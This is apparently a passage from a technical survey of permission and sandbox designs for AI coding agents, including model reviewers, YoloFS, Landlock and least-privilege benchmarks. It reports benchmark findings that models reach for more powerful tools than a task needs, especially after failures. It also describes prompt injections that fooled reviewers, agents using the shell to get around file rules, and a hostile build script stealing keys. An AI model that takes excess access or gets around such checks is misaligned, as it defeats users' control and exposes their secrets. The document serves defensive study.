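OpenAI released a model reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, where they can read files and write inside the project but can't access the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, anything the sandbox permits goes ahead without review. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for approval, and a separate Codex agent decides in the user's place. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

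The sandbox, not the reviewer, prevents most interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the other 720 would each have stopped the user for approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI estimates that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

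The Codex reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. These figures don't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which missed 17% of real overreach, because each company wrote its own test and OpenAI's cases were invented. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company warns that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and never checks harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

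The two products therefore protect against different mistakes. If an agent runs a shell command that deletes uncommitted work in the project, auto mode sends the command to its reviewer. Codex's default sandbox normally allows the same deletion without review, because the project is writable. Codex's reviewer matters more when a command needs to run outside the sandbox. If a build fails in the sandbox and the harness offers to rerun it outside, as in the Rust example, a model decides instead of the programmer. The model can investigate more thoroughly than a tired person would, but if it approves, the hostile build script still runs outside the sandbox.

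Anthropic's August post includes a direct comparison that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times against every model, for 720 attempts per model. No attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review.

Most of that gap comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. With no reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with auto-review. The test used Trajectory Labs' own connection to a web browser, without the safeguards that either company builds into its browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review before the results came out. Willison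 (2026), who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents that year, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation and said he still worried about attacks through malicious third-party packages.

### Letting the reviewer see the effect

Neither a person nor a model reviewer can tell from a command such as `cargo build` what the programs it starts will do. Wu and colleagues tested this situation with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

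With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The same agent model, running in a different harness without any approval step, caused harm in 71.6%. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, from a Chinese developer, and the reviewer was an OpenAI model, so the result tests the design of auto mode more than the product Anthropic's customers use. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks in which the danger was often easier to see, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without approval.

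The researchers also tested their own, stricter reviewer, which saw the full conversation but had no information about effects. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins. It couldn't tell which commands of this kind were dangerous, so it treated them all as risky.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network cut off. The reviewer receives a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, using the same models, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%,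 and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins.

In the researchers' own harness, the sandbox added only about half a second to each approved command, and a typical approval took 3.2 seconds. But Caper can only undo changes inside the container. If a command sends a message or alters a remote server, restoring the copy doesn't reverse that, so the trial run has to stay isolated. The reviewer also still has to predict whether the user would accept the observed effects.

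Like per-action prompting, Caper accepts or rejects each command as a whole, so the reviewer can't give the Rust build access to its package cache while denying it access to the SSH key.

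## How a progressive file permission works

YoloFS decides separately about each file a command tries to open, whereas Caper's reviewer judges the command as a whole. YoloFS therefore has to detect every file access, including those by programs unknown to the harness, and keep an access pending while a person decides whether to allow it.

### A filesystem under every command

When a program asks the kernel to open a path, the kernel passes the request to a filesystem, the software that turns a path such as `src/main.rs` into stored data. Linux can stack one filesystem on another, so that the upper one receives each request first and forwards only what it permits. YoloFS is an upper filesystem made up of 2,700 lines of C inside the kernel and a command-line program, about 8,000 lines of Rust, that starts the agent's commands and shows questions to the user.

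Agents often need files outside the project, so Zhong and colleagues placed YoloFS over the entire disk. When the agent asks to run `cargo build`, a hook (extra code the harness runs before a tool call) passes the command to YoloFS's command-line program. That program starts the build with YoloFS as its root, the folder where every path begins. Cargo and everything it starts can then reach files only through YoloFS, because they have no path that bypasses it.

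This closes the loophole behind 77 of the misuse reports, in which agents used the shell to get around a file rule. Under YoloFS, `cat`, a Python script and a compiled build script all have to open the same path, so the same rule applies to each. The user doesn't have to think of every command that could read the key.

The researchers wrote hooks for Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini that redirect commands through YoloFS. But a built-in file tool such as Read runs in the harness's own process, so its accesses pass through YoloFS only if the harness runs on it too. An earlier version, described on YoloFS's web page *Design and implementation*, let the user either run the whole agent inside YoloFS or send only its commands through it.

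The kernel also uses the root folder to tell the agent's programs from the user's. It treats any program whose root is YoloFS as the agent's and blocks it from changing a rule, answering a permission question or approving changes. The user's terminal runs under the same account, but its root is the ordinary disk, so it can do all three.

### Five policies and the nearest rule

A rule in YoloFS attaches one of five policies to a path. In this table, changing a file includes creating, renaming and deleting it.

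| Policy | Reading or running a file | Changing a file |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Goes through | Goes through |
| `write-ask` | Goes through | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Goes through | Refused |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |

None of the policies gives the agent more access than the user already has. If the user can't change a system file because only an administrator can, an `allow` rule on that file doesn't let the agent change it either.

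A rule on a folder covers everything inside it, except where a rule further down replaces it. To find the policy for a file, YoloFS follows the path from the root towards the file and keeps the last rule it meets. The whole decision looks like this in pseudocode:

```
find_policy(path):
    policy = the policy set on "/"
    for each step from "/" down to path:
        if this step has its own rule:
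            policy = the policy in that rule
    return policy

check(process, operation, path):
    policy = find_policy(path)

    if policy is allow:   permit
    if policy is deny:    refuse

    if operation is a read or a run:
        if policy is read-only or write-ask:   permit
    else:
        if policy is read-only:   refuse

    # Still undecided: any access under "ask",
    # or a change under "write-ask"
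    pause the access
    show the user the process, operation and path
    if no answer comes before the timeout:   refuse
    if the user saves the answer:   store it as a rule
    permit or refuse, as the user answered
```

The nearest rule applies whether it is stricter or looser than the one above it. A user can set `ask` on the home folder, `allow` on a project inside it and `deny` on the project's `.env` file. If the agent needs the list of servers that SSH already trusts, the user can allow access to that one file inside a closed `.ssh` folder. The user can write the rules in any order.

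A build can open thousands of files, so YoloFS has to check permissions quickly. The earlier version of the software stores the policy it found for each file and increases a counter whenever a rule changes. If the counter has changed since the last access, YoloFS looks up the policy again. In the SOSP 2026 measurements, permission checks slowed requests for basic file information by 4% and had almost no effect on most other operations.

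### Holding an access open

Suppose the hostile build script tries to read the SSH key, and the nearest rule is `ask` on the home folder. The kernel pauses the part of the script that made the request. YoloFS sends the path, operation and process name to its command-line program, which asks the user whether to allow the read. When the user answers, the kernel resumes the script, which either gets the file or receives the ordinary "permission denied" error.

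The user sees that a program is trying to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which is much easier to judge than `cargo build`. The path and the operation come from the request that the kernel is about to carry out, so the script can't disguise them. The process name is less reliable because a Linux program can rename itself, so a hostile script could appear as `cargo`.

The user can save an answer as a rule by choosing an option such as "Deny and do not ask again". YoloFS stores these rules in a configuration file for the project and reuses them in later sessions. The user can also add, change or remove rules without waiting for a question, and a change takes effect at the next access. A rule can apply to a single file or to a folder that contains it. Allowing a folder avoids more questions but gives the agent access to more files.

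That configuration file needs its own protection. The kernel rejects direct rule changes from the agent's programs, but if the file sits in a project folder that the agent may edit, a hostile script could try to rewrite the rules for the next session. YoloFS would hold the edit for the user's final review as one of many changed files. A `read-only` rule on the configuration file blocks the edit immediately.

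If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and it means an unanswered request can break a build but can't expose a key.

Pausing programs also risks leaving them stuck. In a discussion of a similar proposal for Linux, the developer Tetsuo Handa warned that if the program that answers the questions gets stuck, every program waiting for an answer gets stuck too. Wang (2026), replying in *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise*, agreed that a program must not be put in charge of its own restrictions, since it could end up waiting for itself. Wang also described a rarer case in which two security systems wait for each other and someone has to kill a process by hand. YoloFS prevents the agent's programs from answering questions, and its timeout ends any wait that gets stuck.

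YoloFS records every question, refusal and rule change. After each command, the agent sees which accesses YoloFS blocked. Without this information, an agent might mistake a blocked read for a build problem and waste time trying to fix it. The user sees the same record at the end of the session, along with the changed files.

### Why containers and Landlock can't do this

Harnesses already use several Linux tools to confine commands. Gemini CLI's sandbox uses Docker, Claude Code's and Copilot's use Bubblewrap, and Codex's and Cursor's use Landlock. Zhong and colleagues argue that none of these tools can adapt to an agent the way progressive permission requires.

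Docker and Bubblewrap create a private view of the disk before a command starts and include only selected folders. To add a folder such as the package cache, the harness has to create a new container or sandbox and restart the build. Linux can attach another folder to a running program's view, but removing it afterwards is difficult.

Landlock refuses access to files instead of hiding them. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each, and the kernel then enforces that list on the program and everything it starts. Any program can do this without administrator rights. But once a list is in force, "only adding more restrictions is allowed", according to Landlock's documentation (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A program can add more lists, up to 16 in all, and each access must satisfy all of them.

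That restriction suits Landlock's intended purpose. A program that opens files from strangers can give up the access it doesn't need, and an attacker who later takes control of the program can't get that access back. But an agent often discovers halfway through a task that it needs access to another folder.

Landlock also can't express the exceptions that YoloFS allows. Within one list, permission for a folder covers everything below it, and no other entry can exclude a file. To allow access to a project but protect its `.env` file, the harness would have to list the project's other files and folders one by one.

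| Mechanism | Can open more files while a command runs | Can close files while a command runs | Can wait for the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker or Bubblewrap | No | No | No |
| Attaching folders to a running program | Yes | With difficulty | No |
| Landlock | No | Yes | No |
| YoloFS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other parts of Linux can pause an access. Wang (2025), in *Landlock supervise*, reviewed three of them:

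- Fanotify, a system for monitoring files, can hold up the opening of a file until another program answers. It can't do this when a program creates, deletes or renames a file, and it isn't designed for ordinary users who want to confine a single program.
- Seccomp's notification feature can intercept any request a program makes to the kernel. To use it safely for files, the sandbox would have to carry out many file operations on the program's behalf, which Wang expected to be extremely complex and slow.
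- A filesystem that runs as an ordinary program, outside the kernel, can also control access. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux apps, does this, but the apps have to be written to work with it, or the sandbox needs administrator rights.

In March 2025, Wang proposed letting Landlock ask the user for permission. In a working demonstration, a user in a restricted shell tried to list the root folder, and the sandbox showed the process and the path with the options "yes", "always" and "no". One intended use was a code editor or terminal that starts with access to the current folder and asks about everything else, to protect against projects that carry password-stealing malware. This is very close to progressive permission, and it came more than a year before YoloFS appeared at SOSP. During the discussion, Wang learned that two other Linux security systems, TOMOYO and Ubuntu's version of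 AppArmor, already had similar prompts.

Landlock doesn't have this feature yet. *[RFC] Landlock* (Suess, 2026) quotes Wang's February 2026 plan to divide the work into three stages. The first adds a way to silence some log messages, the second adds rules that can change while a program is running, and the third adds questions to a supervising program. The October 2026 documentation includes the log setting, but the rules of a running program can still only become stricter. If Landlock adds the other two stages, harnesses could offer progressive permission on ordinary Linux systems without adding a filesystem to the kernel.

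### How staging reduces the number of questions

When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The agent's later commands read the new version, so the agent can edit a source file and then build and test the result. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then apply the changes to the real disk, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't apply its own changes.

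The user therefore doesn't have to approve each edit in advance. In Claude Code's Manual mode, an agent that edits 12 source files may ask 12 times, and each time the user has to judge a piece of unfinished work. With YoloFS and an `allow` rule on the project, the agent makes all 12 edits without asking, and the user reviews the finished result. The user still has to approve sensitive reads in advance, because staging can't undo them.

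Git offers some of the same protection, but it only tracks selected files inside a project. It usually ignores `.env` files and doesn't track the rest of the home folder. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. If a formatting tool has deleted the documentation, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else without involving the user. Similarly, if a refused access stops an installation halfway, the agent can return to the state before the installation started. The user can still inspect the abandoned changes because YoloFS doesn't erase them when the agent goes back.

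Permission rules still apply to staged changes. If the home folder is set to `ask`, YoloFS prompts the user before a program changes the shell configuration there, even though the user could discard that change later. An `allow` rule would avoid the prompt, but it would also let programs read everything it covers. None of the five policies allows changes while asking about reads, although reads can't be undone. `write-ask` allows reads and asks about changes, which suits files that are important but not secret.

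The final review can also become too long to read carefully. In one of the paper's performance tests, based on work on the Linux kernel, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to apply to the disk. A user who approves a list that long without reading it doesn't know what they are allowing, just like a user who approves every prompt.

### A build with a malicious dependency

The following example is invented. Ana is working on a Rust project called `parser`, and one of the packages it depends on has a hostile build script. Her compiler is in a system folder, outside her home folder. Before starting the agent, she has these rules:

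```
/                        read-only   (system programs and libraries)
/tmp                     allow       (temporary files)
/home/ana                ask         (personal files)
/home/ana/parser         allow       (the project)
/home/ana/parser/.env    deny        (the project's passwords)
```

She asks the agent to fix the failing build, and it runs `cargo build`. Six of the accesses that follow show how the rules work.

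| Access | Nearest rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cargo reads the project's list of dependencies, `parser/Cargo.toml` | `allow` on the project | Goes through |
| 2. Cargo reads a package in `/home/ana/.cargo/registry` | `ask` on the home folder | **Question 1.** Ana allows it and saves an `allow` rule for the `registry` folder |
| 3. The compiler reads another package in the same folder | The new `allow` rule on `registry` | Goes through |
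| 4. The hostile script reads Ana's SSH key, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | `ask` on the home folder | **Question 2.** Ana refuses and saves a `deny` rule for the key |
| 5. The hostile script reads `parser/.env` | `deny` on the file | Refused without a question |
| 6. The hostile script removes a password check from `parser/src/auth.rs` | `allow` on the project | Goes through, but YoloFS holds the change for review |

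For the second access, YoloFS starts with `read-only` at the root, switches to `ask` at Ana's home folder, and finds no more specific rule on the way to the package, so it pauses Cargo. Ana recognises the package cache and saves a rule for the whole cache folder so that YoloFS won't ask about each of the hundreds of other packages in it. She doesn't allow access to the whole `.cargo` folder, because it can also hold the token she uses to publish packages.

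The fourth access falls under the same `ask` rule, but this time the file is Ana's SSH key. She can't think of a reason for this build to read it, so she refuses. The fifth access needs no decision from her because she protected the `.env` file in advance. Without that protection, the project's `allow` policy would have applied, and the script would have read the passwords without her knowledge.

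YoloFS permits the sixth access because the agent is supposed to edit source code and the rules don't distinguish the agent's edits from those of a program it started. The original `auth.rs` stays on the disk. After the build, the agent sees that a source file has changed and that YoloFS blocked two reads, which should make it suspicious. It can return to the snapshot before the build and try a different version of the package. If it doesn't notice the problem, the change appears in Ana's final review. She could miss it too, but the blocked read of her SSH key gives her a good reason to look closely.

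The other two schemes give different results for the same six accesses. For per-action prompting, the table assumes that Ana approves `cargo build` and that the harness runs it without a sandbox.

| | Blanket access | Per-action prompting | Progressive permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions during the build | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| SSH key | Script reads it | Script reads it | Refused |
| Passwords in `.env` | Script reads them | Script reads them | Refused |
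| Change to `auth.rs` | On the disk at once | On the disk at once | Waits for Ana's review |
| Questions if the same build runs again | 0 | 1, or 0 if Ana saved a rule for the command | 0 |

For this one command, Ana has to answer more questions under progressive permission than under per-action prompting, and she also has to review the changes at the end. Over a longer session, she answers fewer. If the agent goes on to run eight other commands that use only the project and the package cache, per-action prompting can add eight questions, while progressive permission adds none. The number of questions depends on how many new places the commands reach under progressive permission, rather than how many different commands the agent runs.

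Progressive permission can therefore produce more prompts than per-action prompting. If Ana asks the agent to collect invoices from ten folders in her home directory, it might use a single command. She would then get one prompt under per-action prompting, but could get ten under progressive permission.

The example also assumes that Ana still reads each question, however many she has already answered.

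### What YoloFS doesn't control

YoloFS controls files and has no rules for the network. Zhong and colleagues treat network access and other channels as a separate problem. In the example, the hostile script can read all of Ana's source code except the `.env` file, and YoloFS doesn't stop it from uploading that code.

Landlock could fill part of this gap because it can also restrict network connections, but its rules apply to port numbers, which identify types of service, not to particular websites. If Ana opens the port that Cargo uses to download packages over the web, the script can use the same port to upload her code to any server. She would need a separate tool that limits which sites the build can contact.

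A script might also get a file through another program. If a database server is already running on Ana's computer, for example, the script could send it a request to read a file and return its contents. The server doesn't run on YoloFS, so YoloFS wouldn't detect that access.

Secrets inside an allowed project remain readable unless a more specific rule protects them. Ana knew about her `.env` file, but projects also contain passwords in test data, old log files and forgotten scripts. Git also keeps a saved password in the project's history after someone removes it from the current files. Ana can't block the `.git` folder without preventing the agent from using Git, and a path rule can't block one old password while allowing access to the rest of the history.

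File names can also reveal information, even if the agent never opens the files. In the researchers' tests, agents needed permission to read files outside the project but could list them without asking. Such a list might include names like "divorce settlement" or "biopsy results."

Progressive permission also needs someone available to answer requests. If Ana starts a long task and goes to bed, the first undecided access pauses until the timeout and then fails. The timeout doesn't create a rule, so the next attempt to access the same file pauses again. A good agent may find a way to finish without the file, but a build that needs its package cache will fail. Ana can reduce this risk by adding rules beforehand for the folders she expects the task to need, but then she has to predict part of the work, which progressive permission was meant to avoid.

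YoloFS currently runs only on Linux. It supports kernel versions 6.8 and 7.0, the defaults in Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. macOS and Windows would need a different implementation because the part of YoloFS that pauses and checks each access is written for the Linux kernel.

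## What to grant at the start of a task

The rules Ana wrote before the build spared her some questions, but few people will write such careful rules for every task. Researchers have tried to infer which permissions to grant at the start from things users do anyway: choosing files, describing the task and answering permission questions.

### Files the user chooses or names

An ordinary text editor can open all of the user's files, even when the user only wants it to open one. In CapDesk, an experimental desktop that Mark Miller, Marc Stiegler and colleagues built in the early 2000s, the text editor started with no access to the user's files. When the user clicked "Open", a trusted component called the powerbox displayed the files and gave the editor only the one the user picked. No permission prompt appeared, because picking the file granted access. Sandboxed Mac apps open files in much the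 same way.

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the idea to cameras and other resources in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). In their design, the operating system supplies buttons, such as one for taking a photo, that apps place in their own windows. Clicking the photo button gives the app access to the camera. The system draws the button and checks that the click is real, so an app can't disguise the button or press it without the user.

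Some of this carries over to agents. Starting an agent in a folder is already a choice of this kind, but a coarse one. Ana chose `parser`, which included `.env`. Naming a file is more precise. If Ana writes "use the settings in `~/notes/build.toml`", the harness can let the agent read that file while the rest of her home folder stays on `ask`. The harness has to take the name from Ana's message, not from anywhere in the model's context. Otherwise, a stranger could give the agent access to her SSH key by mentioning it in a bug report. This could still happen if Ana pasted the bug report into her message.

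A file named in the request may also refer to other files. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system that authorises the operations a user's request implies and shows a permission dialog for anything else. A request to read a file and follow its instructions implies only reading that file, so PAUTH should ask before the agent acts on the instructions, unless the user has written the same steps in the request.

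The main difficulty is that an agent finds most of its files by itself. Ana never chooses the package cache, and she may not know where it is. Roesner and Kohno returned to this problem in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that permission requests on phones work because an app needs only a handful of resources and the user is already tapping through its screens. An agent may need many pieces of data for one request, with no screen where the user would naturally select them.

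A file dialog can still help partway through a task. If the agent needs last year's tax return, the harness can ask Ana to pick it, so the agent gets access to one document instead of the folder it would have searched. This works for documents that people recognise, but not for caches and system libraries.

Agents working on the same task may also need different grants. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which applies the tradition behind the powerbox to coding agents, points out that a single policy for the whole task can't provide them. Under such a policy, an agent that only reviews Ana's code would get the same write access as the one that edits it.

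### Predicting permissions from the request

When the user hasn't named the files, a program can try to infer the necessary access from the request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this for office agents, which often hold every permission anyone in the same job might need.

Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The employee's department must be entitled to it, a classifier must predict that the task needs it, and it must not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. Some departments may use particular forbidden combinations because their work requires them. The system makes all these decisions before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads during the task can change them.

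The test used 600 written requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that saw only six examples. Both models gave a confidence score for each permission, and the system required a higher score to grant riskier permissions.

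| Result on 100 requests | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Requests missing at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |

The small model trained quickly enough to be practical, in about 14 minutes. But before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that included leaving fewer than 10% of requests without a needed permission, and neither model met the full standard at any setting. When a model fails to predict a needed permission, the system has to ask the user or let the task fail.

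Noyan also measured how much unnecessary exposure the system removed. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 held 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the total. Adding the classifier, at a slightly stricter setting, raised this to 84.4%.

The 84.4% figure counts every permission the system removes, including those the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In this test, 23% of requests were missing something they needed. Little over-granting remained, however, since only 0.53 of the average 4.85 points agents held were unnecessary. The forbidden combinations added nothing to the score because the classifier never granted one in this test.

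The classifier also depends on an honest task description. If an attacker alters the request, the classifier will grant whatever the altered version needs. For file access, the larger limitation is that the 15 permissions cover broad activities, such as reading a database or sending external email, and can't separate Ana's source code from her SSH key. Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to how broad the permissions are, and a single permission for reading databases accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants.

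### Predicting individual files

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthBench, a benchmark that tests how well models predict the file permissions a task needs. A model receives a task and a description of the computer, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. The benchmark has 120 terminal tasks with human-reviewed permission lists. Programs check whether the agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond OAuth* has a different benchmark with the same name.

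Leading models often wrote policies that left out files the task needed and also included unused or sensitive ones. Making a model more cautious therefore doesn't solve the problem. A cautious policy for Ana's build might exclude `.env` but still omit the package cache, because "fix the failing build" doesn't mention it. To include the cache, the model has to know what files Cargo opens while it runs.

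Giving the models more time to reason didn't help. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently, either granting too much or leaving out too much. Yan and colleagues think the models err because they have to write the whole policy at once, finding every necessary file and rejecting every unnecessary one.

One way to decide what to grant is to have the model first work through the task step by step and list everything it might need, then check each entry for a reason to keep it and for sensitive content. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

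### Learning from earlier decisions

Two people may want different permissions for the same task, so permissions predicted from the request alone can differ from what the user would accept. Wu, Yang and colleagues, a different team from the developers of Caper, studied whether a program could learn these preferences. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data such as travel dates, passport details and bank accounts, choosing to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need, and every question included a warning that this might happen.

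Even so, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the right decision about every item. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

Participants were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful for the task to work. For example, they withheld passport information 54% of the time. They also gave few permanent permissions for cloud storage, the closest thing in the study to a folder of personal files. For travel tasks, they chose "always share" for 18% of cloud storage requests, compared with 44% of calendar requests. The cloud storage requests involved documents such as passport scans.

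People's answers were consistent enough to predict. In entertainment and smart home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. That share was 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel, where the type of data mattered more.

Wu and colleagues built a predictor that combines a language model, given some of the person's earlier decisions as examples, with a component that uses the choices of people with similar answers. The predictor matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the cases where it was most confident, which leaves the rest to the user. Accuracy was 66.9% for someone with no recorded decisions, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8%.

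The predictor found 85.2% of the positive cases, and 92.8% of its positive predictions were correct. If "positive" means a decision to share, then about 70% of the test decisions were to share, and a program that always shared would have scored about 70%, compared with the predictor's 85.1%. About 7% of the predictor's decisions to share would also have gone against the person's wishes.

A more basic problem is that the score measures agreement with the user, not whether the task needed the data. Since participants overshared, a perfect predictor of their choices would overshare too. A harness could limit this by granting files in advance only when the task appears to need them and the user would probably agree, and asking about the rest. Participants also made hypothetical choices about types of data, and their choices may be less predictable for real folders with mixed contents.

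### Why there may be several minimal grants

All these methods are meant to find the least access that a task needs, but a task can have more than one such minimum. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) emphasises that users usually state a goal and leave the agent to choose the steps. Different steps can require different files.

Suppose Ana asks a personal assistant how much she spent on trains this year. The agent could use either of two plans.

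| | Bank plan | Receipt plan |
|---|---|---|
| Files it reads | `~/bank/2026.csv` | The 40 receipts in `~/trains/` |
| Files it doesn't need | The receipts | The bank file |
| What else it reveals | Everything else Ana bought | Where and when she travelled |

Either plan is enough on its own, but neither works if Ana removes any of its files. Neither plan's set of files contains all of the other's. The bank plan opens fewer files but may reveal more. Allowing both plans would give the agent more access than either one needs. Ana could show that each set is minimal by removing permissions one at a time, but that wouldn't help her choose between them.

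A harness can ask the agent for its plan and base the starting grant on that. Ana can then choose between her bank file and her receipts, which is easier than judging an unexplained list of paths. But the agent may open the receipts folder and find three months missing, and then it has to ask for the bank file after all.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) found that a fixed plan can have several minimal grants too. This can happen because online services offer apps a set list of permissions, each covering a bundle of operations. A grant is sufficient if it allows every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. Two minimal grants are incomparable when each allows an operation that the other doesn't.

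For example, more than one permission is sufficient for reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One covers 286 operations, including 144 that can change something. Another covers 565 operations, but only 61 of them can change something. The first is better if the user is more worried about exposure, and the second is better if the user is more worried about damage.

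Xu checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For Microsoft Graph, which gives apps access to Microsoft 365 data, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no single minimum set of permissions, depending on how the app signed in. For Google's services, the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would have this problem in ordinary work.

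File rules mostly avoid this second kind of ambiguity because a harness can write a separate rule for each file in the plan. The ambiguity returns when an agent reaches files through a cloud service that offers only broad permissions.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose the grant with the least additional authority from lists containing both minimal and larger grants. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but picked the one allowing the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

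Adding permissions one step at a time could leave an agent with more access than it would need if the whole task were planned in advance. Xu tested this with 23,448 artificial workflows on Google's services. Choosing the narrowest permission at each step led to a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. This is encouraging for gradual access, although Google's permissions are unusually fine-grained and each workflow stayed within one service.

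### Agents that choose more access than they need

Even a good starting grant leaves the agent some choice of tools. To look up a meeting, it might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens email and files. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 such scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would work.

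In more than 30% of scenarios, six of the 11 models each used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate reached 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The makers of several of these models have since released newer versions.

Tool failures made the models less careful. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. A tight starting grant could have a similar effect if an agent that is refused a file responds by requesting the whole folder. The benchmark didn't test this, because its errors were connection problems, not refusals.

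One possible reason, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests, is that agents plan their work without information about how much power each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by labelling every tool. The label stated whether the tool could read, write or administer, and rated its power from 1 to 10.

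The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points across eight models. Labels of the same length about response times didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to the information about power. With most models, though, the agent still moved to a powerful tool when the ordinary ones failed. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

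### Training agents to use less

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably teach this restraint. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but one used powerful tools only slightly less often (62.5% of scenarios, down from 68.8%), and the other used them more often (60.7%, up from 50.4%).

The team then trained small Qwen models to prefer ordinary tools, first on worked examples and then on simulated tasks that rewarded success with ordinary tools and penalised early use of powerful ones. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell to 27.0%. General knowledge and mathematics scores changed little.

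*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trained agents by running real commands in an isolated environment. Each task limited six kinds of authority, including changing data, reading secrets and contacting outside services. The scoring penalised only authority beyond what the task needed, so an agent that had to edit a file was not penalised for editing it. The scoring also penalised attempts that the environment blocked.

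After training on 1,500 tasks, a small Qwen model completed 98.5% of test runs safely, up from 64.4%. The share of runs that finished the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These results are for the best of three copies that Tu and Tu trained. On a smaller test, that copy completed 97.6% of runs safely, while the other two completed about 86%.

The improvement barely carried over to ToolPrivBench. The researchers then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them written to resemble the benchmark. This table shows how often each version used a powerful tool too early.

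| Version of the model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 more tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The model seems to have learned restraint mainly in situations like those it had practised, and it still benefited from a direct instruction. Training also has no effect on a hostile build script, and Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes around a trained agent.

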